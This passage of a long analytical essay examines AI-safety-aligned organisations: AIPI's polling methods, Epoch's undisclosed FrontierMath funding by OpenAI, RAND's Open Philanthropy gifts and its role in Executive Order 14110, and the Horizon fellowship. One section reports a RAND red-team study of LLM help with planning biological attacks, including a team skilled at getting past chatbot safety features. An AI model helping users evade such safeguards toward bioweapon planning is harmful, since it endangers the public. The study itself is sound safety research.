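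The release was also careless. It gave the figure for an accidental catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down. It said voters preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up by 72% to 8%, but on AI Impacts' list the 8% comes from a different question, in which 82% chose going "slowly and deliberately". If the list is right, AIPI combined the answers to two questions, though the error was only four points. AIPI published its full results, so readers could check.

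AIPI used the same survey for a second release, *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards*. Voters supported, by 65% to 11%, requiring developers to show that advanced models were safe before release. They also supported, by 64% to 13%, a proposal that combined licences for developers, safety evaluations and independent audits, though the question did not let them support audits without licences. According to AI Impacts, respondents read brief arguments before each question.

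Journalists quickly picked up the first poll. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported its results, including 56% support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with 14% opposed and 30% unsure. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for a second poll on 2–6 September, with a margin of error of 3.2 points (AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*). Colson said policymakers and technology companies should pay close attention to the "decisive signals" from voters. AIPI was thus regularly producing poll data for groups that lobbied for regulation.

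### How the wording moves the answers

A poll's margin of error covers only the chance that the people sampled differ from everyone else, not the effect of the question, which can be much larger.

Some people agree with almost any reasonable statement in an agree-disagree question, because they have no firm opinion or because agreeing is easier. This is called acquiescence bias, and it is worst when nobody presents the other side. In early 2023 GovAI asked people in the US and Europe whether AI "requires careful management", and 91% agreed. Even the most enthusiastic AI developer could accept that statement. Such a question can still be useful if researchers repeat it to track changes in opinion. In 2018, 83% agreed. In *Preliminary survey results* (2023), Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues were interested in what kind of management would satisfy the public, which the 91% figure doesn't show.

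Agreement is also weak evidence of how much people care. In June 2023, 59% of Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with 70% of the voters in AIPI's poll. But 68% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Fewer than 1% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). AIPI acknowledged in its launch release that other issues mattered more to voters. AI's low priority weakened AIPI's claim that politicians had an incentive to slow AI down, because politicians can safely ignore opinions that don't affect votes.

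The way a poll introduces a question also matters. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told more than 20,000 adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 69%, with 13% opposed. YouGov asked a modified version about a week later, and support fell to 58%, with 23% opposed. Rethink Priorities presented arguments from both sides that month and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

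These surveys differed in other ways, so the gaps do not exactly measure the effect of wording. Still, the order is what one would expect if a one-sided introduction raises support. AIPI's own question about a pause, which mentioned legal enforcement, got less support than any of these.

Estimates of the probability of extinction depend even more on how the question is asked. One 2023 survey found that the median American put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century at 1%, the third lowest of the six answers offered. Another found a median of 15% for extinction by 2100. Most people have probably never thought about the number and use the options as a guide.

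### What other polls found

The most important difference between AIPI's polls and others was whether they offered a middle answer. Other pollsters let people say that AI was moving at about the right pace, or that they favoured neither side. AI Impacts records no middle answer for AIPI's question about speed.

| Poll | Slow down or too fast | Speed up or too slow | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
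| Public First, March 2023 | 33% | 11% | 39% |
| AIPI, July 2023 | 72% | 12% | none recorded |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 2.5% | 30% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% | 1% | 22% |

The AIMS figures come from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* is perhaps the fairest test of AIPI's claim, because respondents were given an argument for each side and could choose a position in between. They favored slowing down by about two to one, compared with six to one in AIPI's poll.

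AIPI was nevertheless right about the direction of opinion, and a poll with no policy aim confirmed this almost immediately. Pew, a non-partisan research centre, surveyed 11,201 Americans from 31 July to 6 August 2023. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023)). AI Impacts' list reports that 52% were more concerned and 10% more excited. In AIPI's poll, 62% were mainly concerned and 21% mainly excited. Pew therefore found a smaller majority for concern but a higher ratio of concern to excitement.

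Pollsters who don't share AIPI's aims can get similar results when they ask similar questions. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% said companies should get AI right even if it meant slower progress, and 23% favoured rapid progress (The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*). The high figure is unsurprising, since few people want a company to get its product wrong.

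Public opinion has since moved towards AIPI's position. YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, even though respondents could choose a middle answer. Quinnipiac University provides better evidence of a real change because it asked the same question twice. In the first poll, 44% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 38% expected more good (Quinnipiac University, 2025). A year later, the figures were 55% and 34% (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

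*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a research review for GovAI, found a lack of high-quality tracking studies and advised caution in using polls to make decisions. A university center, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, has since started to fill this gap. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats core questions with a probability-based panel, whose members are invited at random. AIPI still uses web panels, including for a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters (AIPI, *AI Toplines*, 2026).

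### Neutral supplier and advocate

Polling on AI didn't have to involve advocacy. In 2018, when GovAI was still part of FHI, it hired YouGov to survey Americans. GovAI (2019) called the findings "more suggestive than conclusive" and mostly just reported them. AIPI hired YouGov five years later and told politicians what to do about the results. A reputable pollster can find a suitable sample and count the answers properly, but the client still decides what to ask and which answers to put in the headline.

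Epoch chose GovAI's approach. It does not lobby or recommend policies, and it says its staff disagree about how the world should handle AI. This helps it win clients who disagree with one another. Besides the two governments, it has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. AIPI would struggle to find such a range of clients, but an undisclosed conflict of interest would damage it less than it would damage Epoch. Readers who know that AIPI wants regulation can discount its numbers accordingly, but they can't correct Epoch's numbers for a bias they don't know about.

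### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch had this problem with FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, it stressed that the problems were new and unpublished, so models could not have seen the answers in training. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark only after that announcement.

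In a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch contractor complained that contributors should have known who was paying and that their work might help improve AI models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had also commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch was still finalizing this set after OpenAI had announced o3's score.

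OpenAI had only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had to trust that it hadn't, and an independent benchmark is supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership. The contract required Epoch to get permission before naming OpenAI in public, and Epoch said it asked for this before the November announcement. But Epoch admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part.

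Epoch now lists its commissioned work on its website, although it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. It says that when choosing clients, it considers whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It continued to work for OpenAI, which paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026.

### Staff departures and Epoch's other interests

Besiroglu caused a different kind of dispute in April 2025, when he and two other Epoch researchers left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch had said in its report on 2022 that it wanted to improve governance of the economic transition that advanced AI would bring. Donors who had funded Epoch to help society prepare for AI could reasonably complain that their money had also trained people to speed up its development.

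Epoch says that its staff are split on AI progress and that the organization is "decidedly neutral" about whether progress is good. It acknowledges that some of its projects may advance AI. On this view, Mechanize did not violate Epoch's neutrality, because Epoch had never promised that its staff would favour caution. This position is consistent, but Epoch's neutrality does not guarantee that its work will reduce risk.

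The departures evidently did not deter Epoch's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave it $8.5 million that month and another $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving has provided about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million in donations whose amounts Epoch lists. Epoch thus depends heavily on a foundation that worries about AI risk, but it also earns fees from AI companies and invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that these investments would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most, but they also give it a financial interest in the growth of the industry it measures.

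## RAND's turn to AI risk

RAND is a non-profit research institute in Santa Monica, California, that has advised the US government on defence since shortly after the Second World War. Unlike Epoch and AIPI, which had to persuade officials to take them seriously, RAND already worked for the Army and the Pentagon. It became one of the community's main footholds in Washington after 2022, when its board appointed a president with long ties to that community and Open Philanthropy began giving him millions of dollars to spend as he chose.

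### Jason Matheny's route to RAND

Jason Matheny, RAND's new president in 2022, began his career in public health. According to RAND's profile of him, *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he was working on an HIV programme in India when he heard that scientists had made the polio virus in a test tube. He realized that someone might eventually do the same with smallpox. He emailed Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and Marshall introduced him to the national security field.

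Matheny worked at FHI before joining the intelligence research agency IARPA to develop better ways to detect biological weapons. He became IARPA's director in 2015 and founded CSET in 2019. From March 2021 he led White House policy on technology and national security. In that role, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, and Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). RAND announced Matheny's appointment in June 2022, after a search committee had considered nearly 200 people (RAND, 2022).

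He had been open about wanting effective altruists to do this kind of work. In a 2017 talk, he told them that there were many useful government jobs they should take, and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He also recommended influencing the government from outside, through contractors and think tanks. These remarks, which were never secret, appear in a hostile 2025 Fox News article, *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI*. In RAND's profile of him, he said he hoped people would remember him for slightly reducing the risk of human extinction.

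### Open Philanthropy's gifts

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. He put the money into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. The foundation said it was impressed by his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. It had also funded CSET while he ran the center.

Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a second gift that October, nearly twice as large as the first. The table also lists the later gifts for AI and emerging technology, up to the one in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

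| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; RAND's graduate school; a new centre for research on China |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
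| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

These gifts come to $32 million. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity, again at Matheny's discretion, to fund pandemic preparedness research and train people for the field. A different team at the foundation recommended that gift, and the AI total excludes it.

The discretion mattered because government clients choose many of the questions RAND studies. The Army, for example, asked it how to pair soldiers with AI-guided machines, according to RAND (2025). With the gifts, Matheny could pay for research on AI that no agency had requested. A donor who shared his concerns could therefore greatly influence what RAND studied without dictating its conclusions.

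### Two centres, fellows and model weights

RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division started with two research centres. The Technology and Security Policy Center studied how AI and biotechnology change the threats countries face and the competition between them. Its director, Jeff Alstott, had worked with Matheny at the White House. The Meselson Center, under the former Google researcher Sella Nevo, worked on biological threats and emerging technologies. Nevo told VentureBeat in December 2023 that it was RAND's youngest centre and one of its smallest (*The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*).

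RAND also took in policy fellows, including some from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose board Matheny sat on. It hired Lennart Heim from GovAI. Its compute researchers estimate how much computing power frontier AI needs and study the use of computing power as a policy tool.

Another major subject was the security of model weights, the numbers that encode everything an AI model has learned. Anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. In 2023, Matheny, Nevo, Alstott and two colleagues wrote a report on the problem, *Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights*. Open Philanthropy helped pay for it.

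RAND has since produced much more detailed instructions for companies. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls against organized criminals and malicious insiders. RAND's researchers adapted them from a standard by NIST, the US standards institute, and expect a company could phase them in within six to twelve months. Stopping the most capable governments is much harder, because they can spend billions and combine hacking with break-ins and spies. RAND has also advised the US government and AI companies on data centres that could withstand such attacks. According to RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), many frontier AI companies now use a security standard that came out of Nevo's work, though this is RAND's own account of its success.

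### The study of biological attack planning

RAND also tested one of the community's most alarming claims, that language models could help terrorists plan a biological attack. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited researchers to play the attackers in 12 teams of three, each working on one of four scenarios. The attackers were a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe in one scenario and a private military company preparing the way for a conventional campaign in another.

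The researchers randomly assigned the teams so that, in each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model called LLM A, and one had the internet and another called LLM B. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biology experts and four security experts then judged the plans.

The judges scored biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for one with no visible flaws. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean:

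**viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)**

A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would therefore get 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5. The lower number makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

The models made no clear difference to the teams' scores. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than those with only the internet, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a summary on LessWrong. The p-values were 0.87 and 0.25, so these gaps could easily have arisen by chance. The judges considered none of the plans viable. The models gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated information that was easy to find online.

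This result was only partly reassuring. Each comparison involved four teams on each side, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues also did not measure how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. They thought that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a model.

One extra team made the result harder to interpret. Partway through the study, RAND added a team very experienced with language models because some of the original teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. The new team had no biological or operational background, yet it scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams, as Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND saw this as further evidence that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to a model. It could also mean that skilled users get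 much more help from a model than ordinary users do, but one team is too few to tell which explanation is right.

The study counts against the idea that RAND's donors determined its findings. Weeks after Politico questioned RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy, RAND published a result that made AI look less dangerous.

The finding applied to models from the summer of 2023, and RAND's later work is more worrying. Persaud, Lee and colleagues found in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) that a model could give relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures, though they warned that their automated grading system needed more rigorous testing. In July 2026 Nevo said that AI models could work with remotely operated laboratories to design and make potentially dangerous products with no human involved,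 and that the models were getting closer to synthesizing pathogens on their own.

These tests measure laboratory skills, while the 2023 experiment measured planning, so the later results do not show that the earlier result was wrong. But the 2023 experiment is no longer good evidence that current models are safe.

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also reviewed more than 1,100 specialized biological AI tools from 76 countries and studied 57 of the most advanced in detail. They put 13 of the 57 in the highest risk category, RAND reported in a 2025 newsletter. Many of the riskiest tools are fully open source, so tests of the large AI companies' chatbots would miss them.

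### The dispute over the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required developers of general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of compute to tell the government about their training, security measures and safety tests.

In mid-December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the story in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to his summary, Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND had helped draft it.

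RAND described its part more modestly. In 2023 a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had supplied expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. These statements can all be true if Matheny was describing his staff's work and their recommendations included draft text. But denying that he had a personal role does little to answer the main point, which was about the organization he ran.

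Nevo objected to Politico's "conspiratorial tone" and told VentureBeat that RAND had been giving research to policymakers for decades. He said his own centre had not known about the order. He also pointed out that the order's rules on protecting model weights resembled voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained months before his report on the subject. This is a good reason to doubt that his report inspired the rules, but it isn't much evidence about what Alstott's centre did.

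Cruz's main evidence of influence was that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if RAND was already helping with the order by then, Alstott might have been recommending policies he knew the White House favoured. RAND had also been giving similar advice in public for months. In March, Matheny (2023) had urged the Senate to have the Department of Homeland Security work with NIST on international AI standards that put privacy, security and safety first.

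Parts of the letter are unreliable. Cruz described the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, although Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic. Cruz wrote in September 2024 that Matheny belonged to the trust that selects some of Anthropic's directors, but VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023.

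Matheny held that position while RAND was helping with the order. The trust's members had no financial stake in Anthropic, so he did not stand to profit. It was still a conflict of interest, because RAND was advising the White House on rules for a company whose board he helped choose.

RAND very probably wrote some of the material that went into Section 4 of the order, and so had more direct access than any of the community's new organizations had shown by then. It is much less certain that the order would have been different without RAND. Cruz's letter does not identify any sentence that RAND wrote, and White House officials, who could also draw on the companies' voluntary commitments and on other advisers, decided what to keep. There is no good evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for particular provisions, although it had paid to expand the team that could supply them.

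RAND said this was policy advice, since officials had asked for it. It resembles the work of Ash Carter's group on the Nunn-Lugar bill. Politico's story showed how uncomfortable such an arrangement can look when one donor with strong views has funded much of the experts' programme.

### The letter to NIST

On 14 December, just before Politico's story appeared, six members of the House Science Committee, three Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to the director of NIST with concerns about AI safety research. Biden's order had given NIST several new tasks, and NIST's new AI Safety Institute was going to award grants to outside groups. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), the members feared that the money would go to research that was secretive or used invalid methods. They complained that findings in the field were "often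 self-referential" and asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would choose grantees.

DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) presented the letter as a warning about groups like RAND. The passages Nextgov quoted criticize AI safety research generally and don't name RAND, so the letter is poor evidence that RAND did anything wrong. It was still awkward for the community, because the signatories came from both parties and objected mostly to the quality of the research. Two of them, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, led the committee that had invited Matheny to testify in June (House Science Committee, 2023).

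### What RAND offered and what it risked

RAND gave the community access to government that a new organization would have needed years to build. Officials could already request its help through its contracts with the armed forces and the research centre it ran for the Department of Homeland Security. Its staff with security clearances could work on threats that the government would not discuss with outsiders. Not all of its AI work needed clearances, and Mouton and colleagues stated that their study had used neither cleared staff nor classified information.

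These connections also helped RAND recruit. Tahira Mammen, who set up the National Security Agency's AI Security Center in 2023, now helps lead RAND's AI security team, according to RAND's *Tahira Nisa Mammen*. For a specialist with 20 years at an intelligence agency, joining a start-up that depended on two or three donors would be a much bigger risk than joining RAND.

The dispute threatened RAND's other advantage, its reputation for being non-partisan. Republicans could now describe RAND's advice on AI as the work of Biden's former officials and their donors. In a Fox News report, an unnamed former Defense Department official accused Matheny of deliberately placing people who shared his AI fears in government and at its contractors. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

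RAND also said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI. That is hard to reconcile with its president's stated hope of reducing the risk of extinction, but it fairly describes much of RAND's research. In 2025, for instance, RAND researchers examined six ways AI might lead to war and concluded that none was likely to cause a major war directly.

RAND adjusted its work after the Trump administration revoked the executive order in January 2025. Its spokesperson said much of its analysis now concerned key parts of the president's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres and energy for AI. One report identified 66 barriers to expanding the power supply and estimated that removing them could add 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030. A group devoted only to catastrophic risk would have found it harder to offer the new administration something it wanted. This work can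 also help companies build AI faster, which many people in the community would see as both good and bad.

### RAND's AI work in 2026

The two original centres merged on 1 October 2025 to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, with Nevo as director. It works on compute, AI security, biological risks and AI's energy needs, and runs a project called Canary with METR to assess the dangers of frontier models. Its AI security teams alone have more than 15 researchers, according to a RAND job advertisement. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* describes much of the centre's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors". Donor money thus still gives the centre the freedom to choose much of its own research, as Open Philanthropy's first gifts did.

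RAND has a separate centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most kinds of work. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, now leads the division that contains both centres. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he argued that the United States and China would find it harder than they hoped to turn a lead in AI into geopolitical dominance, because they would still need resources and markets abroad. His predecessor, Jim Mitre, became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026, and Matheny remained president.

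## The move to Washington and the placement of policy fellows

Matheny's training programme at RAND was part of a wider effort to get people with technical knowledge into the US government and the think tanks around it. Few of the community's organizations moved to Washington between 2020 and 2023. Funders instead paid individuals to work in existing offices there, and by 2023 some of those offices were preparing AI legislation.

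### Who was in Washington

In 2020 CSET was the community's main group in Washington. Open Philanthropy also funded some work at older think tanks there, including AI research by Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security. FHI and GovAI were in Oxford, CSER was in Cambridge, and Open Philanthropy was in San Francisco.

By October 2023 the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit, had fellows in several Senate offices. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, current and former Horizon fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on two congressional committees, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET. The research groups mostly stayed where they were. GovAI was still in Oxford, CLTR and Apollo Research worked from Britain, and ARC Evals was in the San Francisco Bay Area.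 GovAI did not plan a larger presence in Washington until 2026.

The release of ChatGPT explains only part of this shift. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) recruited an extra group of AI fellows for Congress, saying that legislators needed scientific expertise "immediately" (*Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*). But applications for Open Philanthropy's first fellowship had closed on 15 September 2021, more than a year before the release. Open Philanthropy gave a more general reason in its call for applicants, that US government policy would shape the development and effects of AI and biotechnology.

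Most of the leading AI developers were American companies, which Congress could regulate directly, and this probably mattered too. Washington became even more important in October 2022, when the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Both were reasons to favour people who could work inside American institutions over another research group in Oxford.

### The first fellows

The fellowship was the idea of Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had worked briefly as an OpenAI contractor and then helped launch CSET. While recruiting for CSET in 2019, he met people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy specialists and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical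 people somewhere to learn about policy, but few suitable programmes existed.

Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship, and to host it because Zwetsloot had no charity of his own. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each. The total included the programme's running costs and grants to some host organizations.

| Type of host | Fellows | Hosts |
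|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and research centres | 10 | Brookings Institution (2), Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2), Center for Health Security (2), CSET, Center for Strategic and International Studies, Nuclear Threat Initiative, Center for Democracy and Technology |
| Executive branch | 3 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, Department of Health and Human Services |
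| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich, Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science |

Two-thirds of the fellows went to think tanks and only two to Congress. Several worked on biosecurity instead of AI, and one helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. The fellowship soon faced accusations of taking over AI policy, which would have been hard to predict from these placements.

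Zwetsloot launched Horizon as a separate organization in 2022, and it took over the fellowship. All 20 fellows in the second cohort found placements. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent non-profit.

### From application to government job

Applicants for the first two rounds sent a CV, short essays and, for think tank posts, a writing sample. They did not need policy experience. The call for the second round, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, asked for people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI, biosecurity and related technologies. Outside advisers helped review the applications.

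The finalists then trained part-time for about ten weeks, which they could combine with a job or degree. They spent seven to ten hours a week on readings, talks and exercises, and finished with a weekend in Washington. The training covered how government institutions work and how to write for policymakers. Finalists for congressional placements instead trained full-time in Washington for three weeks, in a program that a partner institution helped to run.

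Next, each finalist had to find a host. Programme staff introduced finalists to hiring managers, commented on their applications and coached them for interviews, but the finalist and the host decided on the placement. Finalists seeking posts at think tanks or executive agencies had to leave the programme if they did not find one within two months after training.

Hosts had good reason to want fellows, who were full-time specialists paid by someone else. In 2019, 100 congressional offices were interested in 30 AAAS fellows. The following year a similar programme, TechCongress, received seven offers per fellow. A fellow with several offers can choose an office where the work seems important, so Horizon's fellows could end up in offices involved in AI legislation without Horizon assigning them to particular senators.

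The outside funder paid the fellow while the host supervised the work. Open Philanthropy paid some early fellows directly through a scholarship grant, and a think tank or partner organization paid others, depending mainly on the host's rules. In the second round, junior fellows received $70,000 and others $105,000, plus $15,000 a year for health care. Zwetsloot did not want pay so high that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary.

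Placements lasted six months for junior fellows and a year for the others. Both groups could renew for a second term and could change hosts when they did, for example by moving from a think tank to Congress.

The programme's larger aim was to get fellows into permanent jobs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable charity evaluation, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship was still in policy or public service. Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows at the time. It now puts the share of alumni still in such work at over 90%. These figures don't show how many would have entered policy anyway, because Horizon selects people who want such careers.

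### The law and the older fellowships

Politico cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for non-profits paying fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The act allows temporary assignments between federal agencies and certain outside bodies, including some non-profits. Congress also has its own ethics rules for fellows, so the act alone does not determine what a fellow in a senator's office may do.

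Congressional fellowships are much older than concern about AI. The American Political Science Association says it has placed professionals on congressional staffs since 1953. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. Travis Moore, a former House staffer, modelled TechCongress on that programme because he had struggled to find experts on complicated technology questions. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), TechCongress had placed 140 people in congressional offices by early 2026, and two-thirds of its graduates had moved into public service or non-profits.

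Like Horizon, TechCongress was an outside group paying for AI expertise in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* shows that in January 2023 its fellows were working on AI, among other subjects, for the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff and for Representative Jamaal Bowman.

Horizon was more controversial because its first funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for much of the outside research on AI policy and had strong views about the technology's risks. A health foundation that funds health policy fellows may have views on health policy too, but people disagreed sharply about how much attention catastrophic risk from AI deserved, and Open Philanthropy's main donors had financial links to companies that new laws would affect.

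### The October 2023 investigation

Brendan Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico on 13 October that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. The article appeared two months before Politico's story about RAND and the executive order. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for companies that work on advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

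Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made much the same complaint as AI Now and gave bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy as examples of problems Congress might neglect. She also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition, since few other companies could meet the requirements.

Open Philanthropy was linked to both companies. It gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. The foundation's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided" and said that rules for the most capable models would put extra costs on the richest companies and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz said any profit from his Anthropic investment would go to his philanthropic work.

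The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it in June because it looked like "picking winners". Support for licensing was therefore not simply a favour to the companies linked to Open Philanthropy, though their disagreement does not show which companies would have gained from it.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised a separate ethical objection, that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had specific policy interests or draft laws that might benefit its backers. He described Horizon's fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description blurs the difference between AI companies and a charity with ties to them, but the conflict of interest he identified was real. His rule would be hard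 to apply, however, because it might bar an AI fellow from most AI legislation, the work that makes the fellow useful to an office.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation that appeared independent of a pro-Israel lobbying group and paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. His objection is harder to answer than Stretton's, because disclosure would burden the fellows and their hosts very little.

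Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" exercising influence across Washington, which was only partly fair. Horizon published its fellows' biographies and placements on its website, where Politico found many of its facts, but the organizations were much less open about the money. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon's fellows after the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's budget it provided.

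Tax filings have since disclosed some of Horizon's funding. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, in 2023. Another donor that Horizon had publicly named, the Maurice Amado Foundation, gave $10,000 that year. Funders in Open Philanthropy's circle were clearly still very important to Horizon after the two organizations formally separated.

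Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, direct fellows to particular congressional offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He said its fellows held diverse views on whether AI threatened human existence. He later told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Horizon has a conflict-of-interest policy for selecting fellows, according to a tax filing that Siviq reproduces.

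The denial about screening needs some qualification. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to share any particular worldview. This wasn't a test of belief, since someone can be interested in catastrophic risks and think they are small. But it probably attracted more people worried about such risks than an advertisement for general AI expertise would have.

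### What the fellows did to legislation

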